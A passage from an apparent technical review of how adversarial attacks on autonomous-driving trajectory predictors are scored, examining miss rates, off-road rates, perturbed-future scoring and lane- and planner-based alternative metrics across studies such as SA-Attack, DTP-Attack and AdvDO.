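- A miss must depend on the final or the largest distance. If it depended on the average distance, a 2 m threshold would fit the clean figures, though only loosely. It would fit badly under attack. SA-Attack's result for Trajectron++ with a map, an ADE of 5.34 m and a miss rate of 9%, would require missed forecasts that are 39 m off on average over the whole six seconds.

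The formula also gives a lower limit for the threshold but leaves the upper limit open. If Trajectron++ with a map were off by 103 m in each missed case, the threshold on nuScenes would have to be at least 3.4 m. If the error were a more believable 30 m, the threshold would have to be at least 4.9 m.

Comparisons with other papers also suggest that FDE does not determine miss rate. On nuScenes, Trajectron++ without a map has a miss rate of 19% here, while the constant-speed baseline in Messaoud and colleagues' comparison has a miss rate of 91% with almost the same FDE. Trajectron++ with a map had a lower clean FDE in AdvDO than here (4.10 m), but its miss rate was 35% there and 2% here.

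The two papers' miss thresholds of 5 or 10 m are legitimate for a six-second forecast, and Waymo allows 6 m along the road for fast cars at eight seconds. But with such a threshold, a forecast 4 m to one side of the true position counts as a hit even though it is in another lane. A clean miss rate of 2% therefore doesn't show that the predictor nearly always gets the lane right.

### An off-road rate on a dataset without a map

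Yin and colleagues define the off-road rate as the number of off-road trajectories divided by the number of all trajectories. This counts whole trajectories rather than points, but it doesn't specify where the road ends. On nuScenes, the map's drivable area is the obvious boundary. The boundary is harder to determine on Apolloscape, which Zhang and colleagues list as having no map, yet SA-Attack and DTP-Attack both report an off-road rate for it.

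The trajectory files contain no road edge or drivable area that could serve as a replacement. According to a review of Baidu's 2019 competition by a different group, Zhang and colleagues, each row holds the time step and the object's identity, type, position, size and heading. The wider Apolloscape project includes lane markings labelled in camera images, but using them would mean converting them into a road surface in the same coordinates as the trajectories.

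The clean off-road rates are consistent with the missing map causing the disagreement. The two papers' figures differ by at most 0.1 percentage points on nuScenes, but on Apolloscape the DTP-Attack paper's figure for GRIP++ is seven times the SA-Attack paper's. The two papers may well have used the same map for nuScenes and different substitutes for the missing Apolloscape map.

At least three substitutes are possible, and they would give different rates:

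- A strip of fixed width around the vehicle's true path would count a forecast that ends 5 m to the left as off the road, even on a six-lane street. The off-road rate would then be another kind of miss rate, limited to sideways errors.
- The area that recorded vehicles drove over would leave out any lane that happened to be empty during the recording.
- A road outline drawn by hand would be closest to a real map, but it would depend on where the person drawing it put the kerb.

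DTP-Attack reports that GRIP++ under attack has an off-road rate of 28.1% on Apolloscape and 15.3% on nuScenes, although its final error is less than half as large on Apolloscape (8.09 m against 18.95 m). This could be because Apolloscape's streets are narrower, or because the off-road rate was measured against a narrow substitute for the actual road.

It is also unclear how many forecasts the rate covers. Both papers use 100 scenarios per dataset, and Yin and colleagues describe an attack on one vehicle near the self-driving car. With one forecast per scenario, every off-road rate would be a whole-number percentage, so 0.3% would be impossible. The rate must therefore cover more than one forecast per scenario, cover a different number of scenarios, or count something other than whole trajectories.

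The paper by Yin and colleagues gives neither the miss threshold nor the rule for Apolloscape's roads. Anyone who wants to reproduce the rates would have to look for both in the public code repository that the paper links to, but it is unconfirmed whether the code contains either.

Results on a dataset with a map are easier to interpret. In *EL-Attack*, Bai, Tian and colleagues (2025) ran SA-Attack as a baseline in 250 tests on Argoverse. It produced off-road rates of 14.0% for the predictor VectorNet and 10.4% for the predictor TNT. All their reported off-road rates are multiples of 0.4%, or one test in 250, so they evidently classified each test once, as off-road or not. Some differences are therefore small. Their own attack scored 14.4% on VectorNet, one more off-road forecast than SA-Attack. They did not report a miss rate.

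### What a preset error target does to the miss rate

The miss rate under DTP-Attack depends partly on the target errors that the researchers chose in advance. For attacks on accuracy, the targets are an ADE of 7.5 m and an FDE of 17.5 m on nuScenes, and 3.5 m and 7.5 m on Apolloscape. Once the forecast error passes the target, the attack only reduces the perturbation instead of increasing the error further.

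The final errors therefore cluster just above the target. In the four settings without a map, the mean FDE under attack is 8 to 16% above its target. On nuScenes, the attacked FDEs of 18.95 m for GRIP++ and 19.4 m for Trajectron++ mostly reflect the choice of a 17.5 m target, so they are of little use for judging which predictor is more robust.

The effect on the miss rate depends on whether the miss threshold is above or below the attack's target error. If the target is 7.5 m and ten successful attacks on Apolloscape each stop at a final error of 7.6 m, the miss rate under attack is 100% with a 2 m threshold and zero with an 8 m threshold. With a target of 8.1 m, it would be 100% at the 8 m threshold too, for the same predictor and scenarios. A reader who knows the target but not the threshold cannot tell whether successful attacks count as misses.

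Under a 2 m rule, every successful attack would count as a miss, because a forecast with an ADE of 3.5 m must be at least 3.5 m off at some step. The miss rate would therefore be at least as high as the attack's success rate.

Trajectron++ with a map is the exception to the clustering, with a mean ADE under attack of 4.05 m, far below the target of 7.5 m. At most 54% of its cases can have reached that target, since a larger share would by itself raise the mean above 4.05 m. Its miss rate of 24% therefore includes many failed attacks, whereas the rates for the other settings may come mostly from successful ones.

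For an attack with a preset target, the size of the perturbation is a better measure of robustness than the error. On nuScenes, DTP-Attack needed an average perturbation of 0.12 m for Trajectron++ without a map, 0.21 m for GRIP++ and 0.45 m for Trajectron++ with a map, which often held out even so. By this measure the map helps a great deal, and GRIP++ is harder to mislead than Trajectron++ without a map. On Apolloscape the order is reversed, with 0.29 m for GRIP++ and 0.36 m for Trajectron++. (*DTP-Attack* calls these figures mean squared errors but gives them in metres, so they may be square roots. If they are really in square metres, the typical shifts range from 0.35 m to 0.67 m.)

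*DTP-Attack* does state the thresholds for another rate, the success rate of its directional attacks. An attack succeeds only if the altered history also stays within the limits of a vehicle model. This rate was 41% for Trajectron++ with a map and 76 to 81% in the other settings.

With the map, the average leftward deviation was 2.01 m, just past the sideways threshold of 2 m, but only 41% of attacks across all directions succeeded. One explanation is that many attacks reached the required deviation with a history that no car could drive. If so, the miss rates under attack may also include forecasts from such histories, since the paper doesn't say whether those count.

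### Baselines with limits taken from the new attack

*DTP-Attack* compares its method with two other black-box attacks, one from Zhang and colleagues and one from image classification. Each method gets 1,000 queries per scenario. To make the search spaces comparable, the researchers ran DTP-Attack first and then limited the other two attacks to the perturbation bounds it found.

This arrangement favours whichever attack sets the bounds. Suppose attack A needs a perturbation of 0.2 m to mislead a predictor in one scene and 0.6 m in another, while attack B needs 0.6 m in the first and 0.2 m in the second. Overall they are equally good. If A sets the bound in each scene, A succeeds in both scenes and B only in the second. If B sets the bounds, B succeeds in both and A only in the first.

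The bias may be smaller in practice, because *DTP-Attack* does not specify whether the bounds apply to each scenario or to a whole dataset. If both scenes had the same 0.6 m bound, A and B would tie. Running every attack at the same few preset budgets, such as RobustTraj's 0.5 m and 1 m, would avoid the problem.

The size of the advantage is hard to judge from either paper. Yin and colleagues compare SA-Attack with "search" in bar charts with every metric rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and *DTP-Attack* also uses normalised metrics in its comparison. On such a scale, a bar twice as high could mean a miss rate of 60% instead of 30%, or 6% instead of 3%.

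## Which future counts as correct after a perturbation

An attack on a vehicle's history changes the predictor's input, but researchers normally still score the forecast against the path the vehicle took in the recording. A driver who had really followed the perturbed history might have continued differently, so some misses under attack may be sensible forecasts of a changed manoeuvre. Cao and colleagues gave this as a reason to keep perturbations small. After a large change, it is unclear whether the forecast moved because the predictor is weak or because the history now implies a different manoeuvre.

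Studies that bend the road face a similar problem and build substitute futures. Studies that perturb the history have mostly kept the recorded one.

### A drift of 1 metre, carried forward

Suppose a car drives straight along its lane at 10 m/s. An attack with a 1-metre budget shifts its past positions gradually to the left, from 0 m two seconds ago to 1 m now. The predictor's input then shows a car drifting left at 0.5 m/s. If the predictor extends this drift for six seconds, the forecast ends 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4 m from the recorded path, in the next lane. The ADE is 2.6 m, and the case is a miss under the nuScenes rule.

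Whether the forecast is wrong depends on what the driver does next:

| Driver's next move | Error of the forecast after 6 s | Verdict at 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps drifting into the next lane | 0 m | Hit |
| Straightens out, 1 m left of the recorded path | 3 m | Miss |
| Steers back to the recorded path | 4 m | Miss |

The recorded future matches none of these exactly. Its next position, half a second ahead, is 1 m to the right of the car's line. To reach it while moving left at 0.5 m/s, the car would need a sideways acceleration of 10 m/s², more than tyres with a friction coefficient of 0.7 allow. A driver could not follow the recorded path from the start, but could rejoin it a few seconds later.

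The right future to compare a prediction against also depends on the purpose of the test. In the fake lane change that Zhang and colleagues describe, the attacker deliberately drives straight on. A test of such attacks only needs a future that a car could drive, even if an ordinary driver would be unlikely to drive that way, but a test of whether the predictor predicts ordinary traffic well needs a future that is also likely.

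### Perturbing the future as well as the past

Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) aim to keep the future drivable after the perturbation. Their example is a driver who wants to turn left across the path of a self-driving car while appearing not to. If the perturbed history leaves the driver's car unable to make the turn, a forecast of no turn is correct. But that forecast is still far from the recorded left turn, so the usual measures would count the attack as a success.

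Their attack changes the car's acceleration and curvature, as AdvDO does, but treats the history and the future as one continuous drive. It can change each acceleration by up to 2 m/s² and each curvature by up to 0.05 per metre, and no turn can have a radius below 5 m. To preserve the manoeuvre, it adds a penalty for the distance $d$ from the recorded path, in metres:

$$-\ln(0.9 - d)$$

The penalty is 0.1 on the recorded path, 0.9 at 0.5 m and 4.6 at 0.89 m, and it grows without bound as $d$ approaches 0.9 m. Like the 1-metre budget, the 0.9 m limit is meant to keep the car in its lane. For the future trajectory, $d$ is the shortest distance to any part of the recorded path, so the car may reach points along the path earlier or later than recorded but cannot move far sideways.

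These constraints ensure that a drivable future exists near the recorded path, but not that a driver would choose it. A drift of 0.85 m instead of 1 m in the example would satisfy the constraints, because at 10 m/s the curvature limit lets the car straighten out after drifting about 2 cm further. Yet a predictor that extended this drift would end 3.4 m from the recorded path. Schumann and colleagues still compute ADE and FDE against the recorded future, not the perturbed one.

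The tested attacks have four goals. One attack maximises ADE and another maximises FDE. A false positive collision attack aims to make the predictor forecast a collision that will not happen, so that the self-driving car brakes unnecessarily. A false negative collision attack aims to stop the predictor from forecasting a real collision.

To judge realism, they measured the largest and average shifts in the past positions, and the average acceleration and curvature needed to drive the perturbed history. To judge the effect, they used ADE, FDE and two collision rates, one for the forecasts and one for the perturbed future. They did not report a miss rate or an off-road rate.

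### How much error remained

The tests ran the predictor Trajectron++ on L-GAP, a driving-simulator dataset in which 16 people turned left in front of or behind an oncoming self-driving car. The predictor received 1.2 seconds of history and forecast the next 1.2 seconds. Errors are averaged over 100 predicted paths, because a best-of-$k$ score could hide an attack's effect. All the attacks below could shift each past time step by at most 0.9 m.

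| What the attack changes | ADE, attack on ADE (m) | FDE, attack on FDE (m) | Largest shift, attack on ADE (m) | Mean acceleration, attack on ADE (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.12 | 0.28 | – | 0.5 |
| Past positions, freely | 4.05 | 7.16 | 0.77 | 53.4 |
| Past positions, "search" | 3.07 | 4.12 | 0.71 | 49.4 |
| Past controls | 1.03 | 1.65 | 0.84 | 1.7 |
| Past and future controls | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.9 |

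The first two attacks produced histories that no car could drive, with average accelerations of about 5 g. Most of their effect disappeared once the history had to be drivable. Constraining the future as well removed 85% of the remaining increase in ADE and 52% of the remaining increase in FDE.

The 85% is probably too high. Under the same constraints, the attack on FDE raised ADE to 0.58 m, more than twice what the attack on ADE itself achieved, so the attack on ADE clearly missed much stronger perturbations. For the attacks on FDE, the constraint on the future removed about half of the increase in both measures. Only part of that half can be sensible forecasts that the old scoring wrongly counted as errors, because the constraint also made the perturbations smaller, which weakens an attack whichever future is used for scoring.

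The sample limits what these figures show about turning cars. The paper describes 1,024 left turns, but the master's thesis behind it, *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, reports the same results and states that the car turned left in only 53 of the selected cases and was standing still in the other 973.

*STEP* (Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) later used an attack with limits on the future to test predictors on German roundabouts. The table gives minADE$_6$ in metres for predictors trained on the roundabout data, each under an attack designed against that predictor.

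| Predictor | Clean | 0.25 m budget | 0.5 m budget | 1 m budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 1.74 | 1.82 | 1.99 | 2.32 |
| AutoBot | 1.65 | 14.48 | 14.47 | 14.49 |
| Wayformer | 1.36 | 10.18 | 10.16 | 10.23 |

AutoBot's error was also about 14.5 m under attacks designed against the other two predictors. The paper takes such results as a sign that an attacker would not need access to the exact model. But the error barely depends on the perturbation's size or target, so it may have a different cause, such as the smoothing applied to every perturbed path. In that case it would not measure robustness, even if the future it is computed against is valid. Passing unperturbed histories through the same processing would test whether the smoothing is responsible.

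### Forecasts that look safe before a collision

The false negative collision attack minimises a sum of two terms. Let $\tilde{y}_t$ be the attacking car's perturbed future, $c_t$ the self-driving car's position, and $\bar{y}_t$ and $\bar{y}'_t$ the average forecasts from the original and perturbed histories:

$$\min_{t}\, \lVert \tilde{y}_t - c_t \rVert \;+\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \bar{y}'_t - \bar{y}_t \rVert$$

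The first term steers the attacking car towards the self-driving car, and the second keeps the forecast as it was. When the attack changed the controls, 72% of the perturbed futures ended in a collision. On average, only 1.8% of the predicted paths did, compared with 1.5% without an attack. The ADE was 0.11 to 0.12 m, no worse than on clean data.

A miss rate based on the recorded future would therefore barely change under this attack, because the forecast still matches the recording even though the car no longer follows it. Scoring against the recorded future can leave a dangerous error uncounted, as well as count an error where there is none.

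The predictor is less clearly at fault. The largest shift in the history averaged 5 to 7 cm, so the predictor's input was almost unchanged, and the collision came mainly from what the driver did afterwards. According to the thesis, this attack also does not hold the perturbed future near the recorded path. Even if all 53 left-turning cars collided, they would make up only 5% of the cases, so most of the collisions involved cars that had stood still in the recording, and a waiting car that pulls out is making a different manoeuvre from the recorded one.

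The 72% also needs checking against the attack's limits. A car that starts from rest and accelerates at 2 m/s² covers only about 1.5 m in 1.2 seconds, so many of the supposedly stationary cars must have been already rolling or very close to the self-driving car's path.

### What the partial remedies guarantee

Other studies limit the problem without perturbing the future. The table compares their methods with the one above.

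| Remedy | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Small budget | Each past position is close to the recorded one | Apparent speed and direction can still change a lot |
| Fixed current state | The recorded future starts from the car's actual position, speed and heading | Earlier movements may suggest another manoeuvre |
| Smooth join to the recorded future | A car can drive from the perturbed history onto the recorded path | Whether a driver would do so |
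| Constrained perturbed future | A drivable future exists within 0.9 m sideways of the recorded path | Timing along the path, and whether a driver would choose it |
| Human ratings | People accept the perturbed path by the standard they were given | Anything the raters did not judge |

Even a small perturbation budget can change a car's apparent motion enough to shift its forecast by metres. If an attack moves one position 0.2 m to the right and the next position, half a second later, 0.2 m to the left, the car appears to move left at 0.8 m/s. Extrapolating that motion over Apolloscape's three-second forecast gives an average error of 1.6 m and a final error of 2.6 m. With a 0.2 m budget on that dataset, Zhang and colleagues measured an average sideways deviation of 1.31 m and an 86% increase in ADE. Simple extrapolation could explain much of the sideways deviation, although their limits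 on acceleration exclude the sharpest jumps.

Yin and colleagues deal with such jumps more directly by joining the history smoothly to the recorded future. Zhang and colleagues check the physical limits they set across three recorded positions on each side of the perturbed part. On nuScenes, this check would limit the 1-metre drift in the example to less than 0.2 m.

Schumann and colleagues nevertheless describe "search" as constraining only the past. They attribute the extreme accelerations in their version of it to crashes in L-GAP, which loosen any limit based on the dataset's statistics.

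Human ratings could address likelihood, which the physical checks cannot. But the drivers in the AdvDO study judged only whether perturbed paths broke traffic rules. A more relevant test would be to show people the perturbed history and ask where they expect the car to go. If most of them expect the lane change that the predictor forecast, the miss is weak evidence of a flaw in the predictor.

### How far the two rates depend on the choice

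AdvDO gives the best available indication for the miss rate, because it reports results both with the attack free to change the car's current state and with that state fixed. With the state fixed, the increase in miss rate was only 24 to 56% as large as with it free, depending on the predictor. The rest of the increase required changing the car's position or motion at the moment of the forecast, which also makes the recorded future hard to follow. Some of those additional misses are probably genuine errors, so the comparison shows only how much of the increase is in doubt.

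A study that produces a perturbed future can calculate which cases might change between hit and miss depending on whether it scores against that future or the recorded one. If the two futures stay within 0.9 m of each other at every time step, counting both longitudinal and lateral offset, the choice changes the error used to decide a miss by at most 0.9 m. With a 2 m threshold, a case with an error above 2.9 m is a miss either way, and one with an error below 1.1 m is a hit either way. Only the cases in between can depend on the choice. This bound applies only when the two futures are close, so it does not cover a driver who continues into the next lane.

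The off-road rate needs no true future, so it avoids the choice of which future counts as correct. Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues (2021), in *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?*, took a similar approach with pedestrians. They note that a wrong output is hard to define when the output is a path instead of a category, so they count a failure when the forecasts for two people come closer than a set distance. Instead of the recorded future, the off-road rate relies on the general rule that cars rarely leave the road, and the pedestrian measure on the rule that people rarely walk into each other.

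The rule can still penalise a correct forecast. Suppose the 1-metre drift is to the right and leaves the car's centre 1 m from the kerb. A predictor that extends the drift will forecast the car on the pavement. The off-road rate reasonably counts this as a failure, because a driver could stop the drift within 0.14 m by steering gently, at 0.9 m/s².

Now suppose the attack moves only the last position, by 1 m, and leaves the car's centre 0.25 m from the kerb. The car appears to be moving sideways at 2 m/s, and staying on the road would take a lateral acceleration of 8 m/s², more than the tyres allow. Predicting that the car will leave the road is correct given the perturbed history, but it still raises the predictor's off-road rate.

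Researchers could separate these cases by simulating a car from the perturbed state and checking whether it can stay on the road, much as the lane follower did for bent roads. The constraint on the future already identifies some cases where it can. If the recorded path stays more than 0.9 m inside the edge of the road, the perturbed future also stays on the road, so the car had a drivable path that kept it there.

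## Do the two rates track danger? Lane-based and planner-based alternatives

Even when the true future is certain, a forecast can be dangerous but count as a hit, or be harmless but count as a miss. If a car is in the middle of a 3.7 m lane, a forecast 1.9 m to its left can lie in the oncoming lane and still count as a hit and as on-road. On an empty motorway, a forecast that keeps the car in the correct lane but 2 km/h too slow ends 3.3 m behind the car's true position after six seconds and counts as a miss.

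Some alternative measures use lanes or the direction of traffic, and others test how the self-driving car drives when its planner uses the forecasts. The lane-based measures correct specific errors like these two. The driving tests come closer to measuring danger, but their results depend heavily on the planner.

### Measuring the error along the lane

Schmidt, Monninger and colleagues (2023), in *LMR*, define a lane miss rate, which compares endpoints by lane. For each endpoint, true or predicted, the method finds every lane segment that contains the point and gives it a confidence

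$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{5\text{ m}}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\Delta\alpha}{\pi}\right)$$

where $d$ is the distance to the lane's centreline and $\Delta\alpha$ is the angle between the path and the lane. The true endpoint goes to the segment with the highest confidence. A predicted endpoint can go to several, because lanes overlap at junctions, but only to those within 0.1 of its best confidence. If two centrelines are equally far away, this rules out a lane that is over 36° further out of line with the path.

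The method then measures the distance $\ell$ between the true and predicted points along the lanes. It follows lanes forwards and backwards but never sideways into a neighbouring lane. A mode is a hit if

$$\ell < 0.7\text{ m} + 0.2\text{ s} \times v$$

where $v$ is the road user's average true speed over the forecast. The case is a miss if every scored mode misses. The limit is 2.0 m at 6.67 m/s, the average speed in the test data, but 0.7 m for a stationary car and 6.7 m at 30 m/s. A predicted endpoint outside every lane is always a miss if the true endpoint is in one. If the true endpoint is outside every lane, the method uses the straight-line distance with the same limit.

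This reverses the result in both opening examples. The forecast in the oncoming lane becomes a miss, and the slow forecast on the motorway becomes a hit if the car is travelling at 30 m/s.

But the lane miss rate does not measure sideways errors within a lane. A forecast 1.8 m to the left still counts as a hit, although nearly half the car would be over the line, and it becomes a miss at 1.9 m. The rate also counts a forecast in a neighbouring lane as the same miss whether that lane runs in the same direction or is oncoming.

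Schmidt and colleagues tested three predictors on vehicles in the Argoverse 2 validation set. The rates are percentages:

| Predictor | Miss rate, $k=1$ | Lane miss rate, $k=1$ | Miss rate, $k=6$ | Lane miss rate, $k=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAT-Pred (no map) | 75.69 | 74.27 | 42.60 | 44.29 |
| HiVT | 71.82 | 70.21 | 29.97 | 33.30 |
| LaneGCN | 71.14 | 68.63 | 25.87 | 29.72 |

The ranking is the same in every column, but the gaps change. With six modes, HiVT's miss rate was 16% higher than LaneGCN's by the ordinary measure and 12% higher by the lane-based one. With one mode, the gap was 0.7 percentage points by the ordinary measure and 1.6 by the lane-based one.

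The classification of individual cases as hits or misses changed more than the ranking did. With six modes, at least 3.8% of LaneGCN's cases must have changed from hits to misses, and others changed from misses to hits. The paper shows three examples of each but does not report how many cases changed in each direction. The two rates might differ more under an attack that fakes a lane change, because the errors would then be mostly sideways.

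### Forecasts against the direction of traffic

The off-yaw metric, which Deo and Trivedi reported alongside the off-road rate, does distinguish an oncoming lane from a neighbouring one. Greer, Deo and Trivedi (2020), in *Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving with a Lane Heading Auxiliary Loss*, introduced it. For each step in a predicted path, $\delta$ is the angle between the path and the nearest lane at the step's midpoint, or zero if the angle is at most 45° or the midpoint lies in a junction, where lanes cross. The metric is the average over $N$ cases, $K$ modes and $T$ steps:

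$$R_{\text{off-yaw}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_{n,i,t}$$

Greer and colleagues describe the result as a fraction of trajectories, but the formula gives an average angle, and their table is in radians. On nuScenes, Multipath's 0.37 is about 21°, compared with 6° for the MTP predictor (0.11) and 2° for Deo and Trivedi's model (0.04). Multipath's score could mean that 12% of its steps ran directly against traffic, or that 24% ran at right angles to it.

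The metric gives a score of zero to some forecasts that end in the oncoming lane. A twelve-step path that drifts evenly to the left and ends 1.9 m off scores zero because its last midpoint is only 1.82 m to the left, which is still closer to the car's own lane. If the path is instead 1.9 m to the left from the first predicted point onwards, 11 of the 12 midpoints count as 180° off and the path scores 2.88.

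The exemption for junctions can also give a worse forecast a better score. When Greer and colleagues trained MTP with the off-yaw metric as an extra penalty, its score improved from 0.110 to 0.097 in scenes without junctions but worsened from 0.114 to 0.124 over all scenes. In one Multipath example, a set of paths scored 0.26 lower than another despite following the lanes less well, because 31 more of its points fell in a junction.

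Direction of travel matters because a predictor can avoid leaving the road by making a more dangerous error. When Greer and colleagues trained MTP to stay on the road, they found examples of its paths moving closer to the road but into oncoming traffic. Deo and Trivedi's constant-speed version left the road slightly less often than their full model but had a worse off-yaw score (0.07 against 0.04).

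Rahimi and Alahi use a direction error that also works in junctions. It compares each predicted point with every centreline point, adds the excess distance to the excess angle, and keeps the smallest sum. A path through a junction can thus match the lane it is following even if another lane is closer. Their off-road loss reduced the off-road measure of Autobots on Argoverse 2 from 0.30 to 0.21, but the model's direction error rose slightly, from 3.67 to 3.75.

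### Combining accuracy with diversity

Da and colleagues, whose study appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, argue that a planner needs diverse forecasts at a junction, but only an accurate path on a quiet motorway. Their score, ED-Eva, shifts its weight between diversity and accuracy according to the scene:

$$\text{Score} = P_c \cdot \text{GAD} - (1 - P_c)\cdot \text{ADE}$$

$P_c$ is the estimated probability that the scene is critical, and GAD (GMM-area diversity) measures how widely the forecasts spread. To compute GAD, Da and colleagues fit a mixture of normal distributions to the predicted positions at each time step and reduce it to a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$. They average $\sqrt{\det \Sigma}$, which is proportional to the area of an ellipse around the positions. Standard deviations of 4 m along the road and 0.5 m across it give 2 m².

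A neural network estimates $P_c$ from the recent motion of the self-driving car and its seven nearest neighbours. Da and colleagues trained it on simulated scenes, using a collision check to label the critical ones. On new scenes, 89% of those it flagged as critical were actually critical.

Suppose predictor A has a GAD of 0.35 and an ADE of 1.5 m, while predictor B has a GAD of 0.06 and an ADE of 1.0 m. If $P_c$ is 0.9, A scores higher (0.17 against −0.05) because its predictions are more spread out. If $P_c$ is 0.1, B scores higher (−0.9 against −1.3) because it is more accurate. The formula adds square metres to metres, so measuring in feet would change the relative weight of the two terms.

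GAD also does not reliably measure useful diversity. It is computed without the map, so paths that spread across the pavement raise it. Paths that follow one straight line at different speeds barely raise it because they cover almost no area, although a planner needs to know whether the car ahead may brake.

Da and colleagues tested three neural predictors, each with the same planner, which received six paths per road user. They measured driving performance by collisions, jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration) and efficiency. The table gives the range of correlations across the three predictors. A useful measure would correlate positively with overall driving performance and negatively with collisions.

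| Measure | Correlation with overall driving | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Low ADE | −0.40 to −0.34 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Low FDE | −0.42 to −0.35 | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Low minADE | −0.39 to −0.34 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| GAD alone | −0.59 to 0.61 | −0.19 to 0.10 |
| ED-Eva | 0.18 to 0.27 | −0.16 to −0.11 |

More accurate forecasts went with worse driving overall and had almost no relation to collisions. Speed may explain part of this, because fast traffic produces larger position errors and probably also higher efficiency scores. Consistent with this, low ADE correlated negatively with efficiency, at about −0.3 for each predictor.

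ED-Eva is the only measure in the table whose correlations have the right signs for all three predictors, but those correlations are weak. It accounts for 3 to 7% of the variation in overall driving and 1 to 3% of the variation in collisions. Without the scene classifier, its correlation with driving had the wrong sign (negative) for two of the three predictors.

The correlations also appear to compare different scenes for the same predictor, but someone choosing a predictor needs to compare predictors in the same scenes. $P_c$ depends on the traffic, not the forecasts, so part of the correlation may come from differences in scene difficulty. Correlating $P_c$ alone with driving performance would test this.

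Neither Da and colleagues nor Tran and colleagues, who compared average errors with driving in a simulator, tested the miss rate or the off-road rate. Their results therefore give only indirect reason to doubt that these rates measure danger.

### What a driving test also measures

The case for the two rates is that they are cheap and isolate the predictor. Schmidt and colleagues argue that planner-based measures are complex to implement and depend on the chosen planner or cost function. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, show how large that dependence can be. They ran predictors with two planners in 50 simulated scenes that required the car to interact with others. One planner uses only the most probable mode, and the other prepares separate plans for several modes. These are some of the collision rates:

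| Forecasts from | Planner using one mode | Planner using several modes |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded future (perfect forecasts) | 12% | 2% |
| Wayformer | 14% | 6% |
| Wayformer-Mini | 10% | 4% |
| MTR | 12% | 8% |
| MTR-Mini | 16% | 2% |
| Simple extrapolation | 18% | 4% |

Perfect forecasts with the one-mode planner led to three times as many collisions as simple extrapolation with the other planner. Each collision changes a rate by 2 percentage points, so most differences between predictors come from only one or two scenes. With the one-mode planner, Wayformer-Mini had one fewer collision than the perfect forecasts.

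The planner also affected the ranking by overall driving score. Simple extrapolation scored 0.697 with the one-mode planner, above Wayformer's 0.654. With the other planner, extrapolation had the lowest score, 0.748, compared with 0.837 for Wayformer. A best-of-six miss rate has little relevance to a planner that uses only one mode, so the miss rate of the most probable mode would suit that planner better.

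Driving tests also reflect how fast a predictor runs. In one of Tran and colleagues' tests, a constant-speed predictor that takes 1 ms scored 0.753 in real time, and LaneGCN, which takes 24 ms, scored 0.637. When the simulator ran 30 times slower, the gap almost closed (0.761 against 0.742). A predictor's running time matters for a real car, but a comparison of forecast errors should not include it.

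Like miss rates, collision rates are coarse. Tran and colleagues counted any approach to within 1 m as unsafe because one of their planners rarely caused a collision. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) argues that collision rates hide differences between drives without a crash, and proposes a continuous measure of how closely and for how long a car approaches an unsafe state.

Distance from a recorded path can still be a poor measure of safety, even though these problems make driving tests hard to interpret. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) examined paths that a driving model planned for its own car. Plans from drives that ended in a collision were a median of 1.2 m from the human driver's path, compared with 2.0 m for plans from completed drives. A 2 m limit on average error would therefore have rejected a larger share of the plans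 from completed drives than of those from collisions. The faults in the plans were also concentrated in the middle of the path, which an endpoint rule does not check. These results may not apply to forecasts for other vehicles.

A compromise is to keep a simple rate but compute it while the forecasts are repeatedly updated, as they are on the road. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) compared ordinary training with training in which the predictor learns to correct the results of its own earlier forecasts. The two methods performed about equally when each predictor made a single six-second forecast. When forecasts were updated most often, the new training reduced the off-road rate by 67% on nuScenes and 10% on Argoverse 2, and collisions by 22% and 17% respectively.

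*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) finds that most existing benchmarks either test prediction in isolation or score driving as a whole, and calls for a benchmark that tests prediction under realistic conditions.

### Which alternatives researchers have used under attack

Most of the newer measures have results only on clean data:

| Measure | What it needs besides the forecast | Results under attack |
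|---|---|---|
| Lane miss rate | True future, lane map | None from Schmidt and colleagues |
| Off-yaw | Lane map | None from Greer and colleagues or Deo and Trivedi |
| Direction error | Lane map | None from Rahimi and Alahi, who reported only their off-road measure on bent roads |
| ED-Eva | True future, scene classifier | None from Da and colleagues |
| Directional deviation | True future | Zhang and colleagues; *DTP-Attack* |
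| Planning-weighted errors | True future, cost function | AdvDO |
| The self-driving car's collisions | Planner, simulator | AdvDO |

The false negative collision attack in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* provides another measure: the share of perturbed paths on a collision course that the predictor did not recognise. This share was at least 70% for each of three perturbation methods. It is a more direct measure of danger than a miss rate, but it also depends on how the attacker drives later.

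Off-yaw would be the easiest untested measure to add to an attack study, because it doesn't need the true future and works for both perturbed histories and bent roads. The lane miss rate would work for perturbed histories, but on bent roads it would need a substitute for the true future.

ED-Eva is less suitable because it can improve when an attack succeeds. Suppose an attack on a critical scene ($P_c = 0.9$) scatters the modes, raising ADE from 1 to 3 m and GAD from 0.1 to 1.0 m². The score improves from −0.01 to 0.60, even though ADE has tripled. A perturbed history could also change $P_c$, since the classifier uses the same past positions as the predictor.

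## Why the published rates cannot be compared directly, and what to report

Four sources give results for the same predictor, Trajectron++, on unmodified nuScenes data. Their average errors are nearly equal, but their miss rates range from 2% to 70%:

| Source | Test cases | ADE (m) | Miss rate (%) | Off-road rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes challenge leaderboard | Benchmark test set | 1.88 | 70 | 25 |
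| AdvDO | 150 validation scenes | 1.88 | 35.1 | 7.9 |
| SA-Attack | 100 random scenarios | 1.99 | 2 | 0.3 |
| DTP-Attack | 100 random scenarios | 1.99 | 2 | 0.3 |

Deo and Trivedi list the leaderboard figures for the entry that came third in the challenge. Its ADE and miss rate are for the best of five modes. The other three rows are for the version of Trajectron++ with a map.

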